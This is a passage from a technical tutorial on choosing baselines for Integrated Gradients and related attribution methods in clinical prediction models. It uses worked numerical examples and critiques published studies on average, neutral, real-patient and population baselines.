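If half of the patients are women and the table codes men as 0 and women as 1, the average patient has a sex of 0.5. Suppose the model adds 0.4 to the score for women. With the average patient as the baseline, sex gets an attribution of +0.2 for a woman and −0.2 for a man. With a baseline of 0, it gets +0.4 for a woman and nothing for a man. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) that a zero baseline always gives zero credit to a binary feature whose value is zero. The explanation then depends on an arbitrary coding choice. If men were coded as 1 and women as 0, sex would get −0.4 for a man and nothing for a woman. The average baseline gives the same result under either coding.

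A value of 0.5 for sex is harmless in a linear model, but a neural network has not been trained on such records, so its training does not determine how it should respond to them. A baseline of 0 or 1 does not entirely avoid the problem, because the straight line between the baseline and a patient of the other sex still passes through 0.5. The developer can avoid it by giving the baseline the same sex as the patient. The comparison is then with an average patient of that sex, and sex receives an attribution of zero.

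Columns with several unordered categories need more care. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) give the example of a column with the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3 in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. Zero is one of the categories, so it can't represent a missing value. Averaging the codes doesn't work either. If surgical wards are coded 0, medical wards 1 and cardiac wards 2, the average of a surgical and a cardiac patient is 1, which is the code for a medical ward.

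The usual remedy, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. A row of zeros then belongs to no category. *Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif* uses an all-zero baseline for a network that reads 15-letter stretches of DNA, and justifies it by noting that the input is binary. In the usual coding, with four columns per position, that baseline has no letter at any position, so it can be read as absence but doesn't correspond to any real DNA.

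The attributions for a variable's one-hot columns are also worth adding up before reporting. If the patient is on a cardiac ward and the baseline patient is on a surgical ward, both columns change and IG assigns an attribution to each. The reader wants to know the effect of the ward, which is the sum of the two attributions.

### Values that nobody measured

Hospitals don't measure lactate in every patient. Developers often fill the gaps with the training mean (imputation) and add a missing-value flag, a column that is 1 for a filled-in value and 0 for a real one. If the baseline is the average patient, a filled-in lactate equals the baseline's lactate and gets zero attribution. That seems right, since nobody knows the true value. The flag may still get attribution, because doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, and a model can learn from whether they ordered one.

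The flag also makes it possible to build a baseline that represents not knowing the lactate, by combining the filled-in value with a flag of 1. But IG then divides the credit for the test result between two columns. Let $m$ be the flag, let the filled-in lactate be 2, and suppose lactate enters the score through

$$0.7\,L\,(1 - m) + m$$

This expression gives 2.8 for a patient with a measured lactate of 4 and 1 for the baseline. IG attributes 0.7 of the 1.8 difference to the lactate column and 1.1 to the flag. A clinician who saw only the lactate column would underestimate how much the result mattered, and one who saw the flag would probably conclude that the model relies mostly on whether somebody ordered the test.

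The split arises because the straight line passes through records that are half missing, with a flag of 0.5 and a lactate of 3. In the training data, a flagged lactate is always 2. Reporting the sum of 1.8 as the contribution of the lactate result avoids the misleading split, but the records along the line are still unrealistic.

### The average healthy person

To explain what makes a patient look ill, a developer can use the average of people without the disease as the baseline. Two brain-imaging studies do this. Chan, Yew and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia*, trained a network to recognise schizophrenia from each person's 34,716 correlations in activity between 264 brain regions. Their baseline was the mean of all normal controls in the training data, which they called the "clear choice".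 Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, used the mean scan of cognitively normal people to explain predictions of dementia. Their average maps highlighted the temporal lobe for Alzheimer's disease and the insula for one form of frontotemporal dementia, as clinicians would expect.

Other studies of patients and healthy controls use zeros as the baseline. For example, *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks* uses an all-zero brain image for a network that distinguishes cancer survivors who had chemotherapy from healthy controls. This choice follows the 2017 advice that a baseline should have a near-zero score for the class of interest. Using the mean scan of the healthy controls would have better matched the contrast the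 network learned.

The healthy average is a poor baseline when the healthy people differ from the patients in ways unrelated to the disease. In the four cohorts that Gryshchuk and colleagues pooled, the average age of the cognitively normal participants ranged from 64 to 76, while patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia averaged 62. Brains shrink with age, so a mean over all the normal participants would already include some shrinkage, and IG would attribute too little of the prediction to a younger patient's shrinkage. Averaging only controls of similar age and sex would help. Scanners and laboratories can also differ between hospitals, so the controls should come from the same site as the patient where possible.

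Most people in hospital records were ill enough to need care, so patients without sepsis are usually not healthy. If a developer uses their average as the "healthy" reference patient, the explanation will understate the contribution of any abnormality that is common on the ward.

### A real patient

Averaging patient records can produce values that no patient has, such as a sex halfway between male and female or a tenth of a diagnosis. A real patient's values all occurred together. One way to choose a typical patient is to take the medoid, the patient with the smallest total distance to all the others. Jha and colleagues tried several single references from a comparison group, including its median, a random real sample and a real sample close to the one they were explaining. In their main application, they explained why certain exons are spliced differently in one part of the brain by comparing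 them with exons that cells in every tissue include.

A nearby patient without the disease makes a very specific contrast, since only the features on which the two patients differ can get credit.

A drawback of using a real patient as the baseline is that the explanation also reflects that person's peculiarities. In the last section's invented risk score example, the patient had a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 60, and the average intensive-care patient had a lactate of 2 and a pressure of 75. Two real patients at (2.2, 69) and (1.8, 81) would be equally far from that average, on opposite sides. Using the first as the baseline gives lactate 1.22 and pressure 0.68, while using the second gives lactate 1.42 and pressure 1.56, so the larger attribution shifts from lactate to pressure.

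### Comparisons on tabular data

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, using IG and three other methods. The datasets covered movement sensors, card fraud, crime in American communities, spam and reoffending, and none was clinical. For each explanation, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's predictions deteriorated.

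No baseline was best in every case. Constant baselines, such as a row of zeros, did about as well on average as baselines based on the expected value of the training data. Baselines drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and baselines that used the observation furthest from the one being explained, often did little or no better than a random ranking. The researchers suspect that both often fall outside the range of realistic data. They standardised the continuous columns before the experiment, so zero in those columns meant the average. The good result for constant baselines therefore doesn't support using zeros in raw units.

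Particle physics provides a more direct test of the zero vector. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (December 2024), Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues trained a network on about a million simulated collisions to separate a hypothetical heavy particle from ten known background processes. They objected to a baseline of zeros because some features can't be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction and not an absence of information, and a collision with all features at zero doesn't correspond to any physical object.

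They compared the zero vector with 200 simulated background events, 20 from each process. They computed attributions against each event separately and averaged the results, rather than averaging the events into one baseline. Then they retrained the network on only the $k$ features that each approach ranked highest. The background events gave better accuracy than the zero vector for every $k$ up to about 15. The five features ranked highest with the zero vector also omitted the lepton's momentum and the missing energy, which the physicists expected to matter.

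This is good evidence against defaulting to a zero baseline, but the experiment used 200 realistic background events, so either their realism or their number could explain the improvement. Retraining also measures whether the selected features are useful for the task, but the original network may not have relied on them.

### Baselines at which the model is undecided

All the baselines so far represent a kind of patient, whatever the model's output for that patient. Another approach starts from a neutral output and looks for an input that produces it. *SSBlazer*, a model that predicts breaks in DNA, defines neutral as a predicted probability close to zero, while the methods below define it as an output that favours no class.

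Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that zeros and black images look uninformative to people but may be informative to the model. He proposes measuring the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum-entropy baseline is the input at which $H$ peaks, and a computer can search for it by gradient ascent, changing the input step by step to increase $H$. The same baseline then serves for every prediction.

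Tan first tested this on small artificial tables, where he knew which features determined the label. He tried baselines with the same value in every column and found the explanations were closest to the known answer near the entropy peak. But the test puts a zero baseline at a disadvantage, because the main results explain a record in which every feature is zero. A zero baseline is identical to that record, so IG gives every feature zero credit.

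He then scored the baselines on image classifiers by replacing the pixels that had positive attributions and measuring how uncertain the network became. Higher scores are better.

| Network and images | Zero | Gaussian noise | Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
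| ResNet18, small photographs | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.390 | 0.445 |

The full maximum-entropy baseline performed best on one of the three networks. The test should have favoured it, because Tan used the same baseline to fill in the pixels he removed. These results give little reason to expect this baseline to have an advantage on patient records.

### Two neutral baselines, two explanations

In a two-class model, entropy peaks wherever the probability is 0.5. The maximum-entropy baseline is therefore any point on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model is undecided, and gradient ascent simply returns whichever point it reaches first. If we treat the invented risk score as a logit, its decision boundary is the curve

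$$M' = \frac{4 + L'}{0.06 + 0.005\,L'}$$

The last section compared two baselines on this curve that divide the same total of 3.2 differently, but one of them shared the patient's high lactate of 4. The explanations also disagree when both baselines are closer to normal:

| Neutral baseline $(L', M')$ | Lactate | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 76.92) | 1.97 | 1.23 | 3.2 |
| (2, 85.71) | 1.27 | 1.93 | 3.2 |

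Lactate receives the largest attribution with the first baseline, and blood pressure does with the second. Requiring a neutral output imposes only one equation on the baseline, so the developer still has to choose among many possible baselines. With two features these form a curve, and with thirty they generally form a 29-dimensional surface.

Izzo and colleagues note that infinitely many inputs can share a neutral output, and they suggest a way to choose among them. They developed the method for Shapley values, but IG could use the same baseline. For a model with a single layer, the method sets every risk-raising feature to the same percentile of the data and every risk-lowering feature to the mirror-image percentile, then raises the percentile until the output is neutral. In the example, the baseline might pair the 70th percentile of lactate with the 30th percentile of pressure. The method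 is principled, but the computation needed to extend it to deeper networks grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They also give a definition of neutral that is more useful for medicine: the output at which the decision-maker would change their decision. A probability of 0.5 is often far from that point. If 5% of a ward's patients develop sepsis, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has four times the average risk. That patient's logit attributions sum to +1.56 relative to a risk of 5%, but to −1.39 relative to a probability of 0.5, which makes the record look mostly reassuring.

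### Sampling the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a different way to choose a point on the boundary. Their optimal baseline has to be neutral, lie within the distribution of real data, and be the closest such point to the patient. To find candidates, they use an algorithm called Informed Baseline Search, which works as follows for two classes:

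1. Start from a real record and compute the model's probability $p$.
2. Pick a random training record from the class that the model currently considers less likely.
3. Move the candidate towards that record by a fraction $|p - 0.5| \times \gamma^t$ of the distance, where $t$ counts the steps taken and $\gamma$ is at most 1.
4. Recompute $p$, and repeat from step 2 until it is close enough to 0.5.

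For the patient with a score of 3.2, $p$ is 0.96. With $\gamma = 1$, the first step covers 46% of the distance to the chosen record. If that record is (1, 90), the candidate becomes (2.62, 73.8) and $p$ falls to 0.77. The next step is shorter and may move towards a different patient. The developer repeats the search to find many boundary points, then picks the one closest to the patient.

The paper's halting proof shows that the step length can be zero only on the boundary, but not that the search always reaches it. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the steps shrink whether or not $p$ is approaching 0.5, so the search can stall. Moving towards real records keeps the candidate between real records, but a mixture of a man's record and a woman's still has a fractional value for sex.

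Morasso and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic datasets. Two had two features each; one contained 2,000 samples in four clusters, and the other had classes arranged in spirals. The third had three features. The fourth had 2,500 artificial brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information about the class. Classifier accuracy was 0.995 on the spirals and 0.979 on each of the others. On the two-feature datasets, the boundary points coincided with the boundary found by SplineCAM, an exact method that works only in two dimensions. For the three-feature and image datasets, they relied on a two-dimensional projection, in which the points fell between the classes.

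This is reasonable evidence that the search finds the boundary, but the evidence that the resulting explanations are better is much weaker. The researchers plotted attributions for selected examples and reported that the optimal baseline gave only positive values, while baselines outside the data or far from the sample gave a mixture of signs. They did not score the attributions against a known answer, and they list their reliance on synthetic data as a limitation.

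Using the closest boundary point as the baseline also helps make the attributions positive. At that point, the gradient and the line to the patient are both perpendicular to the boundary, so each feature's difference from the baseline has the same sign as its slope, and their product can't be negative. The slopes may change sign further along the line, so positive attributions are not guaranteed for a curved model.

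A linear model shows what is lost. If $F = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the closest boundary point to a patient $x$ is $x' = x - F(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$, and the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$w_i(x_i - x'_i) = F(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The fraction is the same for every patient. Someone with a very high lactate and a normal pressure gets the same percentage split as someone with a normal lactate and a very low pressure. A finding that lowers a high-risk patient's predicted risk also gets positive credit. Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the average slopes and the distances separately to recover the direction of each effect, but in a linear model the slopes are the same for every patient and the distances differ only in overall size.

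Which neutral record is closest also depends on the units. For the invented score, suppose we measure distance in standard deviations, and pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. If lactate has a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L, the closest neutral record has a lactate of about 1.07 mmol/L and a pressure of about 77.6 mmHg, which gives attributions of 1.92 for lactate and 1.28 for pressure. If lactate has a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L, as it might on a ward with less varied patients, the closest record has a lactate of about 2.95 mmol/L and a pressure of about 93.0 mmHg, and the attributions are 0.65 for lactate and 2.55 for pressure. In raw units, the closest neutral point has a negative lactate, and only the requirement to stay within the data excludes it.

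A baseline could instead differ from the patient only in the features that cause the prediction. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) requires both this and a neutral output in its definition of a perfect counterfactual baseline. Methods that generate a healthy version of a patient aim for this ideal. For a developer who has only a table and a trained model, a boundary baseline is most useful for explaining the decision itself, such as why an alarm sounded. Even then, the boundary should be at the alarm's threshold, and the explanation should state which record on that boundary served as the baseline.

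## Averaging over many reference patients

Averaging attributions over several real patients reduces the influence of any one patient's unusual values. For the two real patients in the last section, (2.2, 69) and (1.8, 81), the average attributions are 1.32 for lactate and 1.12 for pressure, close to those obtained with the average intensive-care patient as the baseline. With a few hundred reference patients, no single record has much influence, and every baseline is still a real patient's record.

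### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced an efficient way to do this, called Expected Gradients. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the reference population, $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over both. The result equals the average of the ordinary IG attributions over the population. Computing those one by one is slow, since 200 reference patients with 50 points on each line would require 10,000 gradients. Expected Gradients samples the patients and the points together:

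1. Draw a reference patient $x'$ from the population and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to the patient, and multiply each partial derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
3. Repeat many times and average.

Suppose the population has only two members, (2, 75) and (1, 90), and the patient is again (4, 60). If the first draw is (1, 90) with $\alpha = 0.3$, the point is (1.9, 81). The slope there is 0.595 in lactate and −0.0695 in pressure, which gives contributions of 1.785 and 2.085. If the second draw is (2, 75) with $\alpha = 0.8$, the contributions are 1.37 and 1.17. Averaging the two draws gives estimates of 1.58 for lactate and 1.63 for pressure. The exact values are 1.60 and 1.65.

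A small sample can put the features in the wrong order. In this example, 20 draws would put lactate ahead of pressure about 13% of the time, and 100 draws about 2% of the time. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their image maps, but found that one draw per record was enough when they used the attributions to guide a network's training. Errors in training average out over many steps, whereas a chart for one patient relies only on its own draws.

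Averaging the completeness equation over the population gives

$$\sum_i EG_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

so the attributions sum to the patient's output minus the population's mean output. If $F$ is a probability and the model's predicted risks are right on average, the mean output is the proportion of patients who develop the disease. On a ward where 5% develop sepsis, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% sum to 15 percentage points. This comes close to the comparison with no information that an auditor might want.

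The reference point is less intuitive with logits. Two reference patients with risks of 1% and 19% have a mean risk of 10%, but their mean logit corresponds to a risk of 4.6%.

A team can check its Expected Gradients attributions by explaining every patient on a ward, using the same ward as the reference population. Each feature's attributions must average to zero across the ward, apart from sampling error, because swapping the patient and the baseline in IG reverses the sign of every attribution.

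Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks that used synthetic data with correlated features. Each benchmark kept or removed the features that a method ranked highest and scored the effect on the model. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of them, usually by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The reported $p$-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence because it treats the benchmarks as independent trials when they overlap heavily. The researchers also used records from 13,000 patients to predict survival after ten years, but that experiment tested whether penalising attributions during training improves a model and didn't compare reference populations.

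### Averaging attributions and averaging patients

Averaging attributions over a population is different from computing them once against the population's average patient. For the two reference patients above, the results are:

| Baseline | Lactate | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 75) | 1.325 | 1.125 | 2.45 |
| (1, 90) | 1.875 | 2.175 | 4.05 |
| Average of the two explanations | 1.60 | 1.65 | 3.25 |
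| Average of the two patients, (1.5, 82.5) | 1.61 | 1.66 | 3.27 |

The totals differ because the two reference patients have a mean score of −0.05, while the average patient has a score of −0.069. In a linear model these would be equal, and so would the attributions. They differ here because the invented score has one nonlinear term, $-0.005LM$. For each feature, the gap between the last two rows is 0.0025 times the covariance of lactate and pressure in the reference population, which is −3.75 here. On a more varied ward, with standard deviations of 2 mmol/L for lactate and 15 mmHg for pressure and a correlation of −0.5, the covariance would be −15 and the gap would be about 0.04 for each feature, so the average patient would still be a good shortcut.

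The gap grows when the model is more curved and the population is more spread out. Suppose a score contains the term $(T - 37)^2$, because both fever and hypothermia are dangerous, and the reference patients have temperatures of 35 °C and 39 °C. The term is 4 for each of them but 0 at their average of 37 °C, so the average patient is healthier than either real one. For a patient at 39.5 °C, temperature gets an attribution of 6.25 if the baseline is the average patient, but only 2.25 if we average the attributions over the two real ones.

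Strong dependence between features has a similar effect. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no features and the model $F = x_1x_2$. Half the population has both features and half has neither, so the mean output is 0.5, and the attributions for a patient with both sum to 0.5. If an analyst draws each feature separately from the data, half of the invented patients have only one feature and a quarter have both, so the mean output falls to 0.25 and the attributions sum to 0.75. The reference sample should therefore consist of whole patient records.

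### Choosing the population

Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients to avoid an arbitrary baseline. It averages over the dataset, which is meant to represent not knowing a feature's value. This removes the arbitrary choice of one record, but someone still has to decide which patients' records to include.

Another invented score rises by 0.05 for each year of age and falls by 0.03 for each mL/min of kidney filtration rate. The patient is 80 years old and has a filtration rate of 55 mL/min. Because the score is linear, the patient's average attributions depend only on the mean age and mean filtration rate of the reference population.

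| Reference population | Mean age | Mean filtration rate | Age | Filtration rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients on the ward | 65 | 70 | +0.75 | +0.45 | +1.20 |
| Healthy adults | 45 | 95 | +1.75 | +1.20 | +2.95 |
| Ward patients aged 80 | 80 | 60 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Comparing the patient with healthy adults gives a much larger total attribution than comparing with the whole ward, and most of it is due to age. Using the third population removes age from the explanation, along with most of the attribution to poor kidney function, because many 80-year-olds have it. A doctor looking for something unusual about this patient may prefer that comparison, but the small attribution to kidney function would mislead a doctor choosing a drug dose that depends on it.

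Sundararajan and Najmi recommend similar matching for a rejected loan application. If the baseline shares the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics, all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. For a clinical model, a baseline that shares the patient's age, sex and medical history would focus the explanation on findings that treatment might alter.

Narrow populations can be small. If a ward has only six patients of the right age and sex, one unusual record has a sixth of the influence, and the explanation again depends on somebody's peculiarities. Widening the age range gives more stable attributions but a looser match. (Generated healthy versions of the same patient would form a narrower population still.)

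### When opposite contrasts cancel

An average over a mixed population can hide large differences. Suppose half the reference patients are stable, with a lactate of 2 and a pressure of 75, and half are in shock, with a lactate of 6 and a pressure of 45. The first risk score then gives these attributions for the patient at (4, 60):

| Reference group | Lactate | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
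| Stable patients | +1.325 | +1.125 | +2.45 |
| Patients in shock | −1.475 | −1.275 | −2.75 |
| Both groups | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.15 |

The last row correctly shows that the patient's score is near the population's average. But a clinician reading that row could easily conclude that lactate and pressure hardly affect the score. The patient is much sicker than the stable patients and much better off than those in shock, so both features matter a great deal in either comparison.

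Reporting the two groups separately solves this problem when the groups are known in advance. Otherwise, a histogram of each feature's attributions across the reference patients would show two clusters. Averaging absolute values would also show that the features matter, giving 1.40 for lactate and 1.20 for pressure, but these averages don't show direction or sum to the difference in output. Hentschel's working paper *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (July 2026) warns that taking absolute values before averaging over baselines produces a different quantity from taking them afterwards. Software that reports "mean absolute attribution" should therefore indicate which it computed.

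### The link to Shapley values

Many clinical teams use Shapley values instead of IG, and they face the same choice of reference. Sundararajan and Najmi call the version in the earlier examples Baseline Shapley. It switches features from the baseline's values to the patient's one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every order. Averaging Baseline Shapley over a population of baselines gives Random Baseline Shapley, just as averaging IG over one gives Expected Gradients.

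Splitting each feature's change into small steps turns Baseline Shapley into IG. Suppose lactate rises from 1 to 4 in 100 steps, pressure falls from 90 to 60 in 100 steps, and all 200 steps occur in a random order. Most orders mix the steps so evenly that the route stays close to the straight line that IG follows. If the model is smooth, the average credit over all orders approaches the IG attribution as the steps become smaller.

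The two methods agree on the invented risk score but not on every model. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the total to divide is 216. IG gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to their values, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG result somewhat more principled here, but they show that each method is the only one to satisfy its own set of axioms. Unlike IG, Baseline Shapley doesn't need gradients, so it also works for decision trees. But an exact calculation for 30 features can require about a billion model outputs, so in practice software samples the feature orders.

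A different version of the Shapley value can give credit to features that the model ignores. As this version adds each feature, it averages the model's output over only those reference patients who share the patient's values for the features added so far. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the model $F = y^2$, which ignores a second feature $x$. Almost everyone in their example has $x = 1$ and a small $y$, but the person whose prediction they explain has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. Either value identifies this person, so the method gives both features the same credit, about 11.25. Using data from 442 people with diabetes, they also fitted a linear model that used only three of ten features, and the method still gave credit to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such results that a model uses a patient's sex. Expected Gradients gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores,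 because the model's slope for that feature is zero everywhere.

### Building baselines from the patient's own values

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, try to bring IG closer to the Shapley value by changing the set of baselines. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, builds each baseline by taking a default record and replacing a random selection of its values with the patient's own. It then runs IG from each baseline and averages the attributions.

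With a default of (1, 90), the method uses that record as the baseline half the time, and (4, 90) and (1, 60) a quarter of the time each. The averaged attributions are 1.46 for lactate and 1.69 for pressure, while the true Shapley values are 1.875 and 2.175. The method understates both because a feature gets an attribution of zero whenever the baseline already has the patient's value for it. Liu and colleagues aim to estimate only the relative contributions, which hardly change: lactate's share is 46% in both cases.

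With more features, the published algorithm departs further from the Shapley value, which gives equal total weight to every possible number of replaced values. With ten features, about 86% of the algorithm's baselines would instead contain either none of the patient's values or nine of them. Liu and colleagues report that their attributions closely matched the pattern of Shapley values in a simulated maze, and they also tested the method on images. More fundamentally, matching the Shapley value is an improvement only for someone who already prefers it to IG.

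### Weighting baselines by a masking test

Expected Gradients gives every reference input the same weight. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some baselines produce better explanations than others and should get more weight. Their method computes IG from each baseline, then masks the highest-ranked pixels until the model's score for the image has halved. A baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the number of pixels this takes. For two baselines that need 10 and 30 pixels, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

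The researchers tested this weighting on seven image classifiers, comparing it with an equal-weight average over the same six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. Weighting reduced the average score as the top-ranked pixels disappear, where lower is better, from 0.0575 to 0.0428. It raised overlap with the object's outline from 0.407 to 0.455. The relative improvements averaged 27% and 12% across the classifiers, and the computation took about 5.7 times as long.

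The first result is partly to be expected, because the method chooses its weights with one masking test and is scored with another. The overlap result depends less on how the weights were chosen, but a classifier may rely on the background, in which case a faithful explanation should highlight pixels outside the object. None of the six baselines was a real photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how weighting would compare with averaging over real records.

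A bigger concern for clinical use is that the weights differ for every patient. The attributions sum to the patient's output minus the weighted mean output of the baselines, so the reference point differs too. Suppose two patients both have a risk score of 3.2, and the baselines are (2, 75) and (1, 90). If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for one patient and the reverse for the other, the attributions sum to 2.85 for the first and 3.65 for the second. A doctor comparing their charts would be comparing attributions measured from different reference points. The masking test also favours baselines that produce short lists of important features, whether or not those baselines suit the doctor's question.

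### Weighting patients by a neutral prediction

Hentschel instead asks why the model makes this prediction rather than a neutral one. He defines the neutral prediction as the best guess without any information about the case. This is the average when predicting a quantity, and the frequency of each class for a classifier, such as 5% for sepsis on the ward above. Many different records can produce the neutral prediction, and Hentschel averages IG over real records whose predictions are close to it.

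Each reference record $x_j$ first gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{F(x_j) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where $f_0$ is the neutral output and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Hentschel suggests setting $\tau$ so that about 5% of the records lie within that distance of $f_0$. The method then adjusts the weights as little as possible so that the weighted mean output is exactly $f_0$.

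For example, let the neutral score and $\tau$ both be 0.5, with (2, 75) and (1, 90) as the only reference patients. Their scores are 0.75 and −0.85, so the first step gives them 97% and 3% of the weight. The second step changes the weights to 84% and 16%, which brings the weighted mean score to 0.5. The attributions are then 1.41 for lactate and 1.29 for pressure, which total 2.70.

Hentschel tests his method on the function $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ with a million simulated records, in which both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neutral output is 2, but a record with average values has an output of 1, so attributions that use it as the baseline add up to the wrong total. Expected Gradients gives the right total but divides it between the features differently from Hentschel's method. Averaged over all the records, Expected Gradients gives both features zero, while his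 method gives +0.44 to $x_1$ and −0.44 to $x_2$, because records with a neutral output tend to have a raised $x_2$. His neutral records also resemble one another more than the reference records in Expected Gradients do, so Expected Gradients needs almost four times as many for the same precision.

Hentschel calls the difference between the two methods a bias in Expected Gradients, but it is a bias only if one accepts his question. Comparing a patient with everyone on the ward is also reasonable. He allows for other questions himself. To explain why a bank rejected one application when it accepted others, he would use the accepted applications as the reference population. He also chose the synthetic function so that the baseline would matter. In his nearly linear model of house prices, all the reasonable baselines give broadly similar attributions.

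Another problem is that medical risks are often very uneven. Suppose 90% of a ward's patients have a predicted risk of 1% and the other 10% have a predicted risk of 41%. The average is 5%, but no patient has a risk near 5%. To make the weighted mean logit neutral, the method has to give the high-risk patients 39% of the weight, nearly four times their share of the ward. The reference population is then not typical of the ward, and none of its patients has a predicted risk near the average. A team can detect this by listing the predicted risks of the most heavily weighted patients.

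## Checking that the baseline and the path stay near real data

Expected Gradients compares a patient only with real patients, but it still evaluates the model on artificial records along the straight line between them. That line usually passes through combinations of values that no patient has, and the model's behaviour on those combinations affects the attributions. A developer can measure how far the line is from real data, and several researchers have proposed baselines or paths meant to stay closer to it.

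### The data manifold

Most combinations of values never occur in a patient record. For example, if a table lists systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure, pulse pressure is always systolic minus diastolic. Every real record therefore lies on a plane in the three-dimensional space of these values.

This plane is a simple case of a data manifold, a possibly curved region of the input space where realistic data lie. A manifold usually has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the tangent space at a record as the directions in which one can move slightly and stay close to the manifold. On the blood pressure plane, these directions include raising systolic and pulse pressure together by 1 mmHg, but not raising pulse pressure alone. The evidence for low-dimensional manifolds comes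 mostly from images. Patient records mix exact relationships, like the one between these pressures, with much looser ones, so closeness to the manifold is often a matter of degree.

"Staying near real data" can mean that the baseline is realistic, that every record on the path is realistic, or that the attributions point along directions in which real data vary. Hospital admission times illustrate why these are separate requirements. Developers often encode the time as a point on a circle of radius 1 and give the model its horizontal and vertical positions as two columns, so that 23:00 and 01:00 are close together. Let midnight be (1, 0) and 6 a.m. be (0, 1).

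If time of admission is encoded as a point on the unit circle and admissions are spread evenly over the day, the average record is (0, 0), the centre of the circle. It is at distance 1 from every real record and corresponds to no time of day. Averaging the embeddings of diagnosis codes carries a similar risk. Midnight is a realistic baseline for a patient admitted at 6 a.m., but the straight line between the two times passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.29 inside the circle, so the points along the path still don't correspond to any time of day.

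Following the circle from midnight to 6 a.m. makes the path realistic too. If the model's output is the second column, the attributions along any path between these times are 0 for the first column and 1 for the second. But around 6 a.m., a slightly earlier or later admission changes almost only the first column, so the attributions, drawn as an arrow, are perpendicular to the direction in which real data vary. An unrealistic baseline can also give attributions that align with the data. If the output is the first column and the baseline is (−1, 1), an impossible time, the arrow for 6 a.m. is (1, 0), which is tangent to the circle at that point.

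### Gradients that the data do not determine

A model's training data constrain its output on realistic records but say little about how it should respond elsewhere. The blood pressure plane makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose a risk score falls by 0.05 for each mmHg of systolic pressure and ignores the other two columns. Now add this term to the score:

$$0.1 \times (\text{pulse pressure} - \text{systolic} + \text{diastolic})$$

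The term is zero for every real patient, so the original and altered models make the same predictions for real patients. For example, a patient might have a blood pressure of 90/60, which gives a pulse pressure of 30, while the baseline is 120/80, which gives a pulse pressure of 40.

| Model | Systolic | Diastolic | Pulse pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
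| Altered | +4.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The explanations differ even though the baseline is realistic. Every record on the straight line is realistic too, because the plane is flat. When the path is realistic, the data constrain the model's output at each step, but they don't determine how IG divides a change in output among columns that always move together. If the path leaves the data between a realistic baseline and the record, the outputs along the way are also unconstrained, although the total is still constrained because it depends only on the outputs at the two ends. With an unrealistic baseline, even the total depends on how the model behaves far from its training data.

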